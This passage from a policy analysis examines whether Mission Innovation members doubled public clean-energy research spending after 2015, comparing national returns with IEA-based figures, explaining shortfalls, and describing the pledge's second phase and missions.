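| Norway | NOK 1,132m | NOK 1,858m | +64% | 300 | 297 | −1% |
| Chile | 2,726m pesos | 5,143m pesos | +89% | 13 | 6 | −52% |
| Finland | €54.9m | €92.9m | +69% | 321 | 189 | −41% |
| South Korea | 561bn won | 903bn won | +61% | 794 | 891 | +12% |
| Australia | A$107m | A$145m | +36% | 182 | 140 | −23% |

To double at a steady rate, spending must grow 52 percent after three years and 32 percent after two, so all six were ahead of schedule by their own count. Inflation is again too small to explain the gap, and exchange rates cannot explain it because the growth rates are the same when measured in each member's own currency.

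### Japan: doubling about a sixth of the budget

Japan's plan, published by Mission Innovation, sets a baseline of 45 billion yen for the 2016 financial year. It covers eight fields: new industrial production processes, lightweight and heat-resistant materials, next-generation batteries, hydrogen, next-generation solar cells, next-generation geothermal power, carbon dioxide capture and use, and the electronics and software that connect the parts of an energy system. It does not cover nuclear power or wind.

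In the same plan, Japan says its public spending on energy and environmental research is second only to that of the United States. The IEA's *Setting the scene* (2021) also ranks Japan second among the agency's members in 2020. Japan spent more than three times as much as South Korea in 2015, according to Atkinson's figures, yet its baseline was $407.5 million, compared with South Korea's $505 million.

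Comparing the baseline with the budget requires both figures to be in the same currency and prices. Mission Innovation converted Japan's return at about 110 yen to the dollar. At purchasing power parity, a dollar is worth a little under 100 yen, so Atkinson's $2,874 million is roughly 280 billion yen. Japanese prices barely rose between 2015 and 2020, so inflation makes little difference. The baseline was therefore about 16 percent of Japan's spending as defined by the IEA.

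The growth of the whole budget depends on that share. If a government declares a share *s* of its budget, raises the declared part by a fraction *g* and changes the rest by a fraction *h*, the whole budget changes by

*s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

If Japan doubled the declared part (*g* = 1) and left the rest alone (*h* = 0), the whole budget would grow by 16 percent, close to Atkinson's figure of 15 percent. The amounts are also similar. Japan supplied about $440 million, or 9 percent, of the $4.9 billion increase that Mission Innovation announced in March 2021. That is nearly 50 billion yen a year above the baseline, while the whole budget in Atkinson's table grew by a little over 40 billion yen. On these figures, Japan used mostly new money to double the part it had promised to double, and the two growth rates differ because that part was such a small share of the budget.

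But the match may be a coincidence, because the IEA's figures for Japan before 2018 leave out the environment ministry's spending, about $0.4 billion. If the data Atkinson used have the same break, almost all of the $437 million increase he found comes from adding that ministry. With the same ministries counted throughout, the budget would have grown by about 1 percent, and spending outside the eight fields would have fallen by almost a fifth. Japan would then have paid for most of the doubling by spending less on other clean-energy research.

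#### A first-year jump and overlapping fields

Japan's declared spending rose by 41 percent in the first year, from $407.5 million to $575 million, then by 15 percent and 4 percent in the next two years. The baseline year probably made the early jump easier. Japan's financial year begins in April, so ministries had already drawn up the baseline budget when the government adopted the strategy that lists the eight fields, in April 2016. The next budget was the first in which they could design projects to fit those fields, or describe existing projects in those terms.

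The breakdown by field in Mission Innovation's *Country Highlights* has a related problem. Japan notes there that the fields overlap, so one project can appear under several headings. The eight amounts add up to 88 billion yen in the baseline year, when the true total was 45 billion, and to 175 billion yen in the third year, when the total was about 76 billion. The average yen was therefore counted about twice at the start and about 2.3 times three years later. Projects may have come to combine more technologies, or officials may have applied the labels more generously. Japan's total should not contain this double counting, but it exaggerates the growth of individual fields, which together rose by 98 percent while the total rose by 68 percent.

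Mission Innovation's country page for Japan mistakenly gives Italy's figures, a baseline of €222.6 million for 2013 and a target of €445.3 million for 2021.

According to its entry for Mission Innovation, Japan later used its supplementary budget for 2020 to set up a Green Innovation Fund of 2 trillion yen, 44 times the baseline, which would support companies for ten years from research to commercial use. But Atkinson's figures for Japan fall by 3 percent between 2020 and 2022, so they cannot include much of the fund.

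### Finland: a small part grew while the rest shrank

Finland promised to double its spending on renewable energy, energy systems, storage, and electricity transmission and distribution. The pledge did not cover energy efficiency, although Finland invests in it because of its cold climate and energy-intensive industry, according to its plan on Mission Innovation's website. The baseline of €54.9 million was between a fifth and a quarter of Finland's spending under the IEA's definition.

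Most or all of Finland's reported growth came from a single scheme. The government had already decided to spend €100 million on demonstrations of new clean-energy technology, and it included this money in its doubling plan, with €20 million in 2016 and €40 million in each of the next two years. Finland's reported spending in the third year was €38 million above the baseline. If that year was 2018 and Finland spent the money as planned, everything else it counted came to about €53 million, slightly less than at the baseline. In 2017 Finland had also started a four-year, €100 million energy programme, so spending on older programmes must have fallen.

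If the declared part of Finland's budget grew by 69 percent and the whole fell by 41 percent, the formula implies that the undeclared part fell by around 70 percent. This estimate is imprecise because Finland's return ends about two years before Atkinson's figures do, but no reasonable adjustment turns the fall into growth.

The likely cause is years of cuts to Finnish research budgets. Vinnova (2023), Sweden's innovation agency, found that the Finnish state's research spending fell relative to GDP from the early 2010s until 2017. The largest cuts were to Tekes, the agency that funded research by companies. Finland's plan had relied on Tekes to seek more money for the four areas. Total state research spending had recovered to almost 1 percent of GDP by 2020, but energy research evidently had not, so the cuts at Tekes are probably not the whole explanation.

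### Norway: one wind farm and the choice of final year

Norway's baseline was its average for 2013 to 2015, and its target was 2,265 million kroner by 2020, according to Mission Innovation. According to Norway's plan for Mission Innovation, both figures cover only money from the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy, although other ministries may also fund relevant research. In dollars, the baseline was a little under half of Atkinson's figure for 2015.

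A narrow scope cannot explain Norway's result, however. Norway reports in its Mission Innovation entry on investments that its spending rose from about $130 million to about $390 million. The declared part started at nearly half of the budget, so tripling it would have raised the total even if Norway had stopped all its other clean-energy research. The Mission Innovation and IEA figures must include large projects in different years or count different amounts for them.

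Norway attributes the doubling mainly to Longship, a project to capture carbon dioxide at industrial plants and store it under the sea, and Hywind Tampen, a floating wind farm. The IEA recorded $242 million for a floating wind farm in 2019. Norway's entire baseline was $140 million, so a grant of that size could by itself double the declared budget in one year. Atkinson compares 2015 with 2020, when the yearly figure no longer included the grant. A comparison ending in 2019 would probably have shown a large increase for Norway.

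Carbon-capture spending also made Norway's earlier returns uneven. Reported spending was 52 percent above the baseline in the first year, when Norway paid for large studies of carbon capture, but only 19 percent above in the second. The third-year figure includes 345 million kroner for the carbon-capture project that Norway still had to confirm. Without it, the increase would have been 34 percent instead of 64 percent, too little to be on course to double.

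Norway also says it increased funding for ordinary research and development, but gives no amount. It promised to try to sustain the higher level for another five years, subject to yearly budgets. In Atkinson's figures, Norwegian spending rose to $355 million in 2021, then fell to $282 million in 2022, 6 percent less than in 2015. Norway could therefore meet a single-year target without a lasting budget increase.

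### Chile: a budget small enough for one project to change

Chile's baseline was $4.2 million and its 2020 target was $9 million, according to Mission Innovation. In its plan, Chile acknowledged that it had no official definition of clean energy.

Chile spends so little that a few grants determine the trend. Research on biofuels made up 45 percent of Chile's baseline and disappeared from the return the following year. Spending on solar research more than tripled that year and accounted for most of the growth up to the second year. In the third year Chile reported hydrogen and fuel-cell research for the first time, at almost 1.6 billion pesos, while spending on everything else fell by 27 percent. These changes fit the projects Chile described to Mission Innovation: a centre developing solar panels for the Atacama desert, and two groups of companies and universities, set up in 2018, working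 on mining trucks that run partly or wholly on hydrogen.

In Atkinson's figures, Chile's whole budget was $6 million in 2020, less than Chile reported for its declared part alone two years earlier, so a narrow baseline does not explain the fall in these figures either. Spending may have dropped when particular projects ended, but incomplete data are at least as likely an explanation. The IEA still had no comparable budget for Chile in mid-2016, so the 2015 figure must have been compiled later.

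The figures after 2020 also suggest that the data are missing some spending. In 2019 Chile invited bids for a Clean Technology Institute, planned to run for at least ten years on more than $10 million a year. One year of that funding would have been enough to pass the $9 million target. Chile then announced a funding round of up to $50 million for hydrogen equipment, according to Mission Innovation, though much of that would probably pay for installing electrolysers rather than for research. Atkinson lists $4 million for Chile in 2021 and $5 million in 2022, too little to cover either project. Either Chile had not yet paid out the money or the IEA data omit it. The reported 52 percent fall is therefore weak evidence that Chile cut its research spending. The evidence that Chile doubled it is not much stronger, since it rests on about $4 million of new spending.

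### South Korea and Australia

South Korea set itself a later deadline, the 2021 financial year, according to Mission Innovation's *Republic of Korea*. In its Mission Innovation entry for 2020, it reported public spending of 1,132.6 billion won in 2021, 106 percent more than in 2016. Unlike China, it separated ministries' money from that of state-owned companies. Government spending had risen by 89.6 percent to 860 billion won, and state-owned companies' spending by 152.6 percent to 270 billion won. Those increases imply a starting total of about 560 billion won, the same as the declared baseline, and overall growth of 102 percent rather than 106. Government spending alone fell slightly short of doubling, so South Korea doubled its total only because it included the companies.

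State-owned companies probably account for much of the gap between South Korea's return and the IEA-based figures. At purchasing power parity, the return's 2021 total is about $1.3 billion, compared with $958 million in Atkinson's table. Government spending alone is about $1 billion, close to Atkinson's figure. But at the baseline, government spending was only around three-quarters of the IEA-based total. Officials therefore seem to have counted a larger share of the budget by 2021, either by moving money towards the chosen fields or by classifying more programmes under them.

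Australia's return leaves out demonstration projects, which make the IEA figures much more erratic. Between 2017 and 2021, Australia put A$50 million, almost half its yearly baseline, into a single pilot project to ship hydrogen to Japan. In Atkinson's figures, Australian spending was 23 percent below its 2015 level in 2020 but 65 percent above it in 2022, so whether it appears to have fallen or risen depends on the final year chosen.

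Mission Innovation gives Australia's baseline as A$108 million and its doubled target as A$208 million, although twice the baseline would be A$216 million. In its Mission Innovation entry for 2020, Australia warned that progress was "not expected to be linear" and that it would have no figure for 2020–21 until early 2022.

### The case for a narrow baseline, and the objection

Japan had a reasonable argument for counting only eight fields. Four days before the Paris launch, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced that the government would choose promising technologies and strengthen research on them (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2016). Tying the pledge to those technologies directed new money to them. Japan could have met a promise to double the whole budget by spending more on fields it considered less promising.

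A narrow promise was also easier to afford. Doubling everything the IEA counts would have cost Japan another 280 billion yen a year, and its plan already warned of "financial constraints". If a government cannot find that much, it may do more good by spending another 45 billion yen on its priorities than by making a larger promise that it then ignores.

Several of these countries also started from a high level. ITIF's *New Ranking Shows Norway, Finland, Japan, US Lead Mission Innovation Clean* (2019) placed Norway, Finland and Japan among the largest contributors to clean-energy innovation relative to their economies, and the Netherlands among the smallest in the developed world. Finland spent 0.137 percent of GDP on clean-energy research in 2015, the highest share in Atkinson's table. Even after its budget fell by 41 percent, it spent one and a half times as much relative to GDP as the Netherlands,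 which had reported a doubling.

A government can raise the part of its research spending that it declares under the pledge by moving money into it from other research. Sometimes this is the kind of change the pledge was meant to bring about, such as a move from coal to solar research. South Korea's Mission Innovation plan describes a strategy by seven ministries to "refocus" energy research on clean energy. But in Japan, moving money from wind to solar cells would have raised the reported figure without increasing total clean-energy research.

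An outsider can detect such a shift only by checking whether the whole clean-energy budget grew by about as much as the declared part. Finland's clearly did not. Japan's did if the IEA's coverage stayed the same, but not if the added ministry explains the growth. Although Japan has published its budgets for decades, the answer depends on how that ministry's $0.4 billion entered the data.

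## Why most members fell short, and whether the pledge raised spending

Most members that missed the target had set aside too little new money for clean-energy research, or had fixed their budgets before they made the pledge. Changes of government and the pandemic explain much less. Whether the pledge raised spending at all is harder to establish. A study of eight large economies found faster growth after 2015, but all eight were founding members, so it could not easily separate the pledge's effect from that of other changes around the same time.

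### Four members that were behind after three years

Germany, France, Italy and the European Commission declared a combined baseline of €2.1 billion a year, so they had to raise annual spending by the same amount to double it. By their third year they had raised it by €375 million. A member on a steady path to doubling would have been 52 percent above its baseline by then. The table gives the figures they sent to Mission Innovation, in millions of euros.

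| Member | Baseline | First year | Second year | Third year | Change by the third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 450 | 526 | 677 | 661 | +47% |
| France | 440 | 502 | 488 | 471 | +7% |
| Italy | 223 | 191 | 193 | 211 | −5% |
| European Commission | 989 | 1,119 | 1,335 | 1,134 (partial) | +15% |

Germany was only about €20 million short of the steady path, but its spending had stopped growing. To double on time, it needed to raise spending by 17 percent in each of the last two years. Its main new measure was the Living Labs, a set of large demonstration projects with a budget of €100 million a year, which would have closed about two-fifths of the remaining gap. According to Mission Innovation, Germany published the research programme behind them in September 2018, announced 21 selected projects in July 2019, and started the first ones in early 2020, more than four years after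 the launch in Paris.

Germany's return includes three programmes that began after the launch and that Germany does not report to the IEA. This is probably one reason its own figures show growth of 47 percent in three years, while Atkinson's show 26 percent in five. Germany also left the core funding of its research institutes out of its baseline, and that money may have grown more slowly.

France's 7 percent increase depends on basic research that it began to count after the baseline. Its spending on basic energy research that fits no single technology rose from €13 million in the first year to €59 million in the third. Without that item, French spending in the third year was €412 million, 6 percent below the baseline. Between the first and third years, spending on solar research fell by a fifth and on biofuels research by more than a third.

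From late 2017 a French public investment programme gave ADEME, the national environment agency, €1 billion for the energy transition. But €400 million of this was for buying shares in first-of-a-kind commercial projects, which is closer to deployment than to research. The large increase in French spending came after the pledge's deadline. In September 2020 the government presented a €100 billion recovery plan and adopted a hydrogen strategy worth €7 billion by 2030, according to Mission Innovation. In Atkinson's table, French spending then more than doubled, from $2.3 billion in 2020 to $4.8 billion in 2022. The recovery plan is a more likely cause of this increase than the pledge, which had already expired.

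Italy reported spending less than it had in 2013, but its figures left out €49 million that one ministry had allocated in 2018. Including that money brings the total to about €259 million, 17 percent above the baseline, and Italy would still have needed about €185 million more a year by 2021. The budget laws for 2018 and 2019 provided €15 million and up to €40 million, each for the whole period from 2019 to 2021. Together they secured at most €55 million of the €400 million in Italy's plan. Italy expected the other €345 million, which it needed to reach its target, "in the near future."

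### A budget fixed before the pledge

The European Commission had the least freedom to raise its total. Its clean-energy research money came from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. EU governments and the European Parliament had settled the programme's overall budget before it began. About €10 billion was for clean energy, according to EACCNY. The Commission joined Mission Innovation more than two years into the programme and planned to double its yearly spending to almost €2 billion by 2020.

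This plan seems to have required no new money. If the Commission had spent €1 billion in each of 2014 and 2015, and then increased spending by 14.9 percent a year, the seven-year total would have been about €9.7 billion, almost exactly what Horizon 2020 already had for clean energy. The Commission could double its yearly spending by spending more of the allocation in the later years.

The Commission still missed the target. In the second year, its spending was 35 percent above the baseline, slightly ahead of the pace for a steady doubling. The third-year figure is incomplete, so a better guide is the Commission's share of the increase that Mission Innovation announced in March 2021. That share was 9 percent, or about €375 million, which puts the Commission's spending 38 percent above its baseline in the fourth year. A steady doubling would have required 74 percent by then. Atkinson's figure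 for 2015 to 2020, 40 percent, is almost the same as the Commission's own.

One difficulty was that the Commission could direct only part of the money to energy. Horizon 2020's energy section had about €1.9 billion for clean-energy research from 2018 to 2020, or roughly €630 million a year. The rest of the €2 billion planned for 2020 had to come from other sections, including the European Research Council, whose spending on energy depends on what scientists propose to study.

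A multi-year budget can also help a government keep a pledge. Britain's Spending Review set departments' budgets for years ahead, and the Treasury finished it five days before the launch, with an increase for energy research included. To budget for its pledge in the same way, the Commission would have needed to make it in 2013, when the size of Horizon 2020 was still undecided, or to have a deadline a few years into the next programme.

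Late increases were common elsewhere. According to ITIF's 2019 index, summarised in Informed Infrastructure's *New Ranking Shows Norway, Finland, Japan, U.S. Lead in “Mission Innovation”*, nine countries and the EU were spending less than in 2015. In Atkinson's table, six of these ten (South Korea, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the EU) were spending more than in 2015 by 2020. Some of the change may come from revisions to the data, but slow budget cycles would produce the same pattern.

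### Comparing the explanations

About a dozen well-documented cases are too few to show which cause mattered most, especially since several causes often occurred together, but they are enough to make some explanations less likely.

The clearest pattern is in the money from identifiable new budget lines. The table compares the yearly amount of this money with the yearly increase each member had promised.

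| Member | Named new money | Share of the promised increase | Doubled, according to Mission Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $242m in one year, for a floating wind farm | More than all of it | Yes |
| Finland | €40m a year in 2017 and 2018 | 73% | No |
| Canada | C$187m a year, mostly from 2017 | 48% | Yes |
| Netherlands | €36m in 2018 | 36% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | £50m a year from 2016 | 25% | Yes |
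| Germany | €100m a year from 2019 | 22% | No |
| Italy | €18m a year from 2019 | 8% | No |
| European Commission | None beyond Horizon 2020 | 0% | No |

Of the five members whose named money covered at least a quarter of the promised increase, all but Finland are on Mission Innovation's list. Finland is probably missing because its demonstration money was due to run out two years before the deadline. None of the three members whose named money covered less than a quarter is on the list. The gap between Britain's 25 percent and Germany's 22 percent is too small to mean much by itself, and Britain also found money in other departments. But the timing fits the same pattern, since the British, Canadian and Dutch money began to arrive by 2018 and the German and Italian money only in 2019.

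Whether governments had identified specific funding helps explain which of them reached the target. It doesn't show whether the pledge caused the increases, since Britain and Finland had decided on theirs before the pledge.

Large baselines were harder to double. The United States, China, the European Commission, Germany, France and South Korea each declared a baseline above $500 million. None of them is on the list, although South Korea reported doubling its baseline by its later deadline of 2021. The largest baseline on the list is Japan's, at $407.5 million. One wind farm or hydrogen project can double a small budget, but doubling a large one requires expanding many programmes at once.

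Members that already spent heavily relative to GDP also tended to add less. In 2015, seven members in Atkinson's table spent more than the table's average of 0.047 percent of GDP. By 2020, their spending had fallen by an average of 1 percent, while spending by the eleven members below that average had risen by an average of 25 percent. Hannon had doubted that the biggest spenders would go on doubling. Part of the difference may be chance, because a large project in 2015 raises a country's starting share and makes a later fall more likely. Australia and Chile were exceptions to the pattern, since they began with some of the lowest shares and still cut their spending in these figures.

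A narrow baseline made doubling cheaper but did not guarantee it. Japan doubled a small part of its budget, but Canada also reported a doubling, even though its baseline was wide. Italy counted little more than half of its budget in its baseline and made almost no progress.

A change of leader does not distinguish the members that kept the pledge from those that fell short. In the United States, Trump tried to cut the spending that Obama had promised to double, but Congress increased energy research funding more under Trump than in response to Obama's last request. Germany fell short even though Angela Merkel was chancellor throughout the five years, while Britain doubled its spending under three prime ministers, all from the same party. Italy had four governments between 2016 and 2020, which may have made it harder to turn a plan into a budget.

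The record better fits the explanation that governments kept the pledge when whoever controlled the money had agreed to it. The British Treasury had agreed to an increase before the launch, and Canada's government wrote the pledge into its 2017 budget. In the United States, Obama made the promise, but Congress controlled the money. Italy's plan relied on sums that its budget laws had not yet provided. Japan, however, reported a doubling even though it had warned that "financial constraints" might get in the way. Finance ministries also tend to agree to what a government already wants, so their consent may be a sign of political will rather than a separate cause.

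The cases cannot show whether outside review would have helped, because the pledge appointed no outsider to check members' progress. Reporting to the IEA is the nearest substitute, and it made no obvious difference. Britain and Canada had different results from Finland and Italy, though all four report to the agency.

Mission Innovation assessed its own progress and announced in May 2019 that members were "on track", with spending 13, 39 and 55 percent above their baselines in the first three years. IISD, a think tank that follows international negotiations, repeated the conclusion. A steady doubling requires increases of 15, 32 and 52 percent, so the claim was correct for the members it counted. However, it left out the United States, which had 43 percent of the combined baseline. Myslikova and Jaffe (2020), in *Global research on clean energy must go on*, estimated that total spending by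 all members had grown by roughly 40 percent by 2018. By that estimate, the group was already behind when it declared itself on track. An outside reviewer who counted every member could have told ministers this while they still had time to adjust their budgets.

The pandemic came too late to be the main cause of the shortfall. Growth in members' reported spending had already slowed. Spending was 55 percent above the baselines in the third year and about 60 percent above in the fourth, when a steady doubling required 74 percent, though the two figures cover slightly different sets of members. For many members the fourth year was 2019, before the pandemic. Myslikova and Jaffe also report that growth in Chinese spending slowed that year and that Indian spending fell by almost 30 percent.

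Some governments responded to the pandemic by spending more. Germany gave research projects extra funding and put €700 million of stimulus money into three hydrogen research projects, according to Mission Innovation. The 16 members with figures for both 2020 and 2021 in Atkinson's table spent 5 percent more in 2021. The pandemic may still have delayed projects in the final year. In March 2021, Mission Innovation's Secretariat wrote that the pandemic's effect on programmes and budgets was not yet clear.

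### The study of eight large economies

*Energy Innovation Funding and Institutions in Major Economies* (Meckling, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic attempt to explain why governments increased this spending. It covers China, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2000 to 2018. It uses one dataset on public budgets for energy research, development and demonstration, and another on 57 public institutions working on energy innovation, such as ARPA-E in the United States and the Carbon Trust in Britain.

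The researchers tested three possible drivers of spending growth: stimulus spending after the 2008 financial crisis, cooperation through Mission Innovation, and competition from China. They looked for statistical associations between these drivers and spending on "new clean" energy, which includes renewables, hydrogen, efficiency and storage but not nuclear power. They also examined government reports to see how officials justified the spending.

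- **Financial crisis:** Stimulus spending had no significant association with new clean energy. It went with higher spending on fossil-fuel and nuclear research.
- **Competition from China:** This went with gradual growth. Chinese clean-energy research budgets grew by more than 10 percent in every year but one between 2003 and 2014, and other governments increasingly cited the Chinese threat to justify their own spending.
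- **Mission Innovation:** Membership went with what Meckling and colleagues call "punctuated change", meaning a jump in growth rather than a gradual rise. According to the University of Cambridge, spending on both new clean and nuclear energy rose significantly for at least three years after the launch, and government documents gave Mission Innovation as a reason.

Meckling summarised the study in *Global ‘coopetition’ accelerates public investment in energy innovation* (2022), published by Cipher, an outlet supported by Breakthrough Energy, which is a partner of Mission Innovation. He wrote that the large economies had increased their funding "significantly" but gave no figure for the pledge's effect, and neither do the announcements from Cambridge and Berkeley. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, but the effect can still be small.

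#### How large the effect could be

UC Berkeley's *New Study Examines Drivers of Government Investment in Energy Innovation* reports that energy research spending by seven of the eight economies (all but India) rose from $10.9 billion in 2001 to $20.1 billion in 2018. New clean energy's share of the total rose from 46 to 63 percent, while nuclear power's fell from 42 to 24 percent. Combined spending on the two therefore grew by about 82 percent in 17 years, or 3.6 percent a year. At that pace, it would grow by roughly 19 percent in five years.

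In Atkinson's table, spending grew by 27 percent between 2015 and 2020. The two measures cover different countries, most importantly because Atkinson has no data for China, but both include clean energy and nuclear power. If spending would otherwise have followed the long-run trend, the pledge had raised members' annual spending by about $1.6 billion by 2020. If spending would otherwise have stayed flat, the pledge accounted for the whole increase of $5.7 billion.

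Neither assumption is obviously right. The trend includes the first three years of the pledge, which makes the effect look smaller. But spending fell sharply in the years before the pledge, according to Hannon's figures, so some recovery was likely anyway. Other changes after 2015 could also account for part of the $1.6 billion.

#### Why the association may not be the pledge's effect

All eight economies in the study joined Mission Innovation on the same day, so the comparison is between the years before the pledge and the years after it. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement two weeks after the launch, and it could have raised research spending even without Mission Innovation.

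The effect of the pledge is also hard to separate from that of competition from China. Meckling and colleagues date China's emergence as a major force across clean technology to 2014, one year before the launch. Their data end in 2018, which leaves three yearly figures per country after the pledge. A sudden jump in spending fits a pledge better than it fits slowly increasing competition, but three years is a short period for telling the two apart.

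Governments also chose whether to join, and those that already planned to spend more, like the Dutch government, could easily make the promise. Official documents that cite the pledge are only weak evidence that it motivated spending, since a British minister linked it to plans that the government had already published.

Spending by smaller members also casts doubt on whether the pledge raised spending. Meckling found that smaller economies did not significantly increase their spending, and Atkinson's figures agree. The six countries from Meckling's study that appear in Atkinson's table increased their spending by 29 percent between 2015 and 2020, while eleven smaller members increased theirs by 11 percent. Excluding Canada and the Netherlands, spending by the remaining nine fell by 2 percent. All these countries had made the same pledge, but the large economies had more reason to fear losing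 industries to China, so competition explains the difference at least as well as the pledge does.

Combined spending by Belgium and Spain, the two apparent non-members in Atkinson's table, rose by 30 percent, slightly more than the members' 27 percent. Two countries are too few for a reliable comparison, especially since spending rose by 66 percent in one and fell by 19 percent in the other, but their figures don't suggest that membership raised spending.

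Individual budgets are better evidence than these totals because they show when a government decided to spend and what reasons it gave. Canada's budgets are the clearest sign that the pledge raised spending, while much of the growth elsewhere was planned or under way before the pledge. The pledge therefore probably raised total spending, but by an amount closer to the lower of the two estimates.

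### Success or "mostly talk"

The strongest evidence for Gallagher and Myslikova's view that the pledge succeeded is the comparison with a similar promise in 2009, after which spending fell. After 2015 it rose year after year, even in the United States under a president who wanted to cut it. Myslikova and Jaffe wrote that Mission Innovation "did what it said on the tin", and governments had pledged only to "seek to" double their spending. An ambitious target that governments miss is better policy than a modest one they meet if it leads to more research.

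Gallagher and Myslikova also credit Mission Innovation with encouraging competition beyond the rich countries, naming China, Brazil, Mexico, India and Chile as emerging players. The budget data that members shared were another benefit.

Some of the evidence that the pledge raised spending is weaker than it looks. Myslikova and Jaffe report that members had invested nearly $55 billion by 2018, but only about $10 billion of that can be an increase, because three years at the original $15 billion a year would have come to $45 billion.

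Atkinson, writing for ITIF, called Mission Innovation "mostly talk with little action". He argued that spending should be measured as a share of GDP, because a growing economy gives a government more money without any greater effort. On that measure, too, only Britain doubled its spending. He also compared governments' statements with their budgets. Finland called climate change the biggest global security challenge, yet its research spending fell by 45 percent as a share of GDP. Denmark warned of the need to act immediately, but its spending fell by 18 percent on the same measure.

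Denmark's own return, however, shows spending rising 66 percent in three years, from 292 million kroner to 486 million, with wind research making up more than two-fifths of the final total. Denmark may have increased the part it declared while the rest shrank, as Finland did, or the wind money may have been a temporary peak. Either way, it had taken some action on its promise, even though its whole research budget was smaller by 2020.

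The two sides agree that the members did not double their spending. Atkinson compares the results with the promise, and Gallagher and Myslikova compare them with the years before. Neither comparison shows what governments would have spent without the pledge. "Mostly talk" is a fair description of Italy's plan, which depended on money that nobody had approved. It is too harsh for Canada and for the group as a whole, whose spending rose by about a quarter. But calling the pledge a success credits it with increases that governments had often already planned.

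### Falling solar and wind prices

Gallagher and Myslikova also note that between 2015 and 2020 the cost of a common type of solar panel fell by an estimated 57 percent, and the cost of electricity from offshore wind by 24 percent. Solar capacity in member countries rose by 265 percent. They argue that these results show the value of a global effort, and that Mission Innovation's purpose was to reduce costs.

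The pledge is unlikely to have caused the fall in wind and solar prices, because there was too little time. Most governments could not change their budgets until 2016 or 2017. They then had to invite proposals, choose projects and sign grants before researchers could do the work. After that, a company had to turn a result into a product and build a factory before it could affect the market price. Even Germany's Living Labs, which used technology already close to market, began only in 2020, the last year of the price data. The Hamilton Project (2019) attributes the lower cost of wind and solar energy to innovation "over the past decades".

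Several members also cut spending on solar research during these years, so extra spending cannot explain lower prices in those countries. Germany, France, the Netherlands and the European Commission together reported €282 million for solar research in their first year after the baseline and €245 million in their third. Some of the fall comes from Commission projects that had not been signed, but the total would still have been lower if the Commission's solar spending had matched the previous year's. Britain's spending on solar research fell from £25 million to £17 million.

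Meckling points to manufacturing instead. Chinese companies came to dominate solar panel production in the 2000s, and competitors in Europe and the United States went bankrupt. European and US governments then spent less on solar research for several years. In that period, cheaper panels led to lower research spending and were not the result of higher spending.

Myslikova and Jaffe partly concede the point about timing. They attribute the lower costs to investment under Mission Innovation, but write that this investment built on innovation and funding from before 2015, which led to economies of scale. Earlier public research probably did help make solar power cheap. That is a good argument for funding research, but it does not show that this pledge worked.

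Critics have to allow for the same delay. ITIF reported that clean-energy patent applications fell by 39 percent between 2011 and 2016, but almost all of the fall came before the pledge could have had any effect. ITIF's *Mission Critical* (2022) found that start-up investment and early markets were the only strong parts of the clean-energy innovation system in 2021, and that most of the growth was in vehicles. But 2021 is also early to judge research that governments began to fund in 2017 or 2018. That research may not affect prices until the late 2020s or the 2030s, when its effect will be hard to distinguish from that of the much larger sums that France, Germany and others committed from 2020.

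## The second phase since 2021, without a doubling target

On 31 May 2021 the members of Mission Innovation agreed to "sustain, and wherever possible increase" their research spending in a second phase, but set no numerical target. They also promised to publish national plans and to join missions, which are international programmes that each focus on a single technology, such as hydrogen. Public spending on energy research kept rising worldwide until 2023. But in the countries with comparable figures, almost all the early growth came from France, and the joint projects have stayed small compared with national budgets.

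### What members agreed to do

In 2015 each government promised to "seek to double" its spending. Under the new text, a government keeps its promise even if its budget stays level, because it has to increase spending only "wherever possible" and may find an increase too difficult. Mission Innovation set no new baseline and did not specify whether "level" means in cash or after inflation. The new text explicitly covers demonstration as well as research and development, which the old pledge had left unclear.

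The change to reporting probably matters more. The 2015 statement committed each country to publish information about its research every year. In 2021 members agreed to report progress on a "National Innovation Pathway", a plan running to at least 2030 in which each government describes its energy scenarios, the technologies it needs, how it will develop them and how it will measure the results. Governments choose their own measures and don't have to include spending.

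The other duties are more specific than anything in the 2015 statement. Each member must take a leading role in at least one mission or in the Innovation Platform, which tracks new technologies and connects researchers with investors. Members also contribute to the Secretariat, send senior representatives to the annual ministerial meeting and support a Technical Advisory Group that reviews the missions. A government can do most of this without increasing its research budget.

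As in 2015, the publicity described a stronger commitment than the text did. Mission Innovation's (2021) press release at the launch on 2 June described members as "committed to increase investment".

### Why the number was dropped

When Mission Innovation launched the second phase, it did not explain why it had dropped the doubling target. Its 2019 evaluation had concluded that members were on track to double their spending, which gave no reason to abandon the target. In January 2020 the Secretariat published a paper on what to do after 2020, based partly on interviews with senior officials. According to IISD, the paper found that public investment was rising slowly and was still low as a share of GDP. Those findings would have been an argument for keeping a spending target.

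But much of the paper dealt with obstacles that research money alone does not remove. New energy technologies spread slowly because existing equipment lasts for decades and buyers have little reason to pay extra for a cleaner product. The paper recommended more demonstrations, early markets and experiments coordinated between countries. At the launch, Jonah Goldman of Breakthrough Energy, Mission Innovation's private partner, similarly welcomed a greater focus on "deployment, scale and market creation".

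A second doubling would also have been awkward to negotiate. By June 2021 Mission Innovation credited eight members with doubling their spending, after adding Finland and South Korea to its earlier list of six. A new target set in the same way would have required those eight to double again, when most other members had not finished the first doubling.

With Finland added, the list now includes all five members that had identified new money for at least a quarter of their promised increase. The release's claim that the European Commission's increase was 75 percent or more is harder to accept, because Mission Innovation's own earlier figures and Atkinson's table both point to about 40 percent.

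Ministers agreed to a second phase in September 2020, when Trump was still president, so officials probably began drafting it without expecting the United States, the largest member, to accept a numerical target. By the launch in 2021, the American government was no longer an obvious obstacle. President Biden wanted a large increase in research spending, and his climate envoy, John Kerry, spoke at the event.

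### How the missions work

The missions replaced a set of "Innovation Challenges" that, according to Atkinson, had given too little attention to some of the sectors that are hardest to decarbonise. Members began with three:

| Mission | Led by | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power systems | China, Italy, United Kingdom | Show that grids in different climates can run reliably and affordably on up to 100% variable renewable energy |
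| Hydrogen | Australia, Chile, United Kingdom, United States, European Union | Cut the full cost of clean hydrogen to $2 per kilogram and deliver at least 100 "hydrogen valleys" |
| Shipping | Denmark, Norway, United States, with two industry bodies | Make ships able to run on zero-emission fuels at least 5% of the deep-sea fleet |

Four more followed, on heavy industry, cities, carbon dioxide removal and biorefineries.

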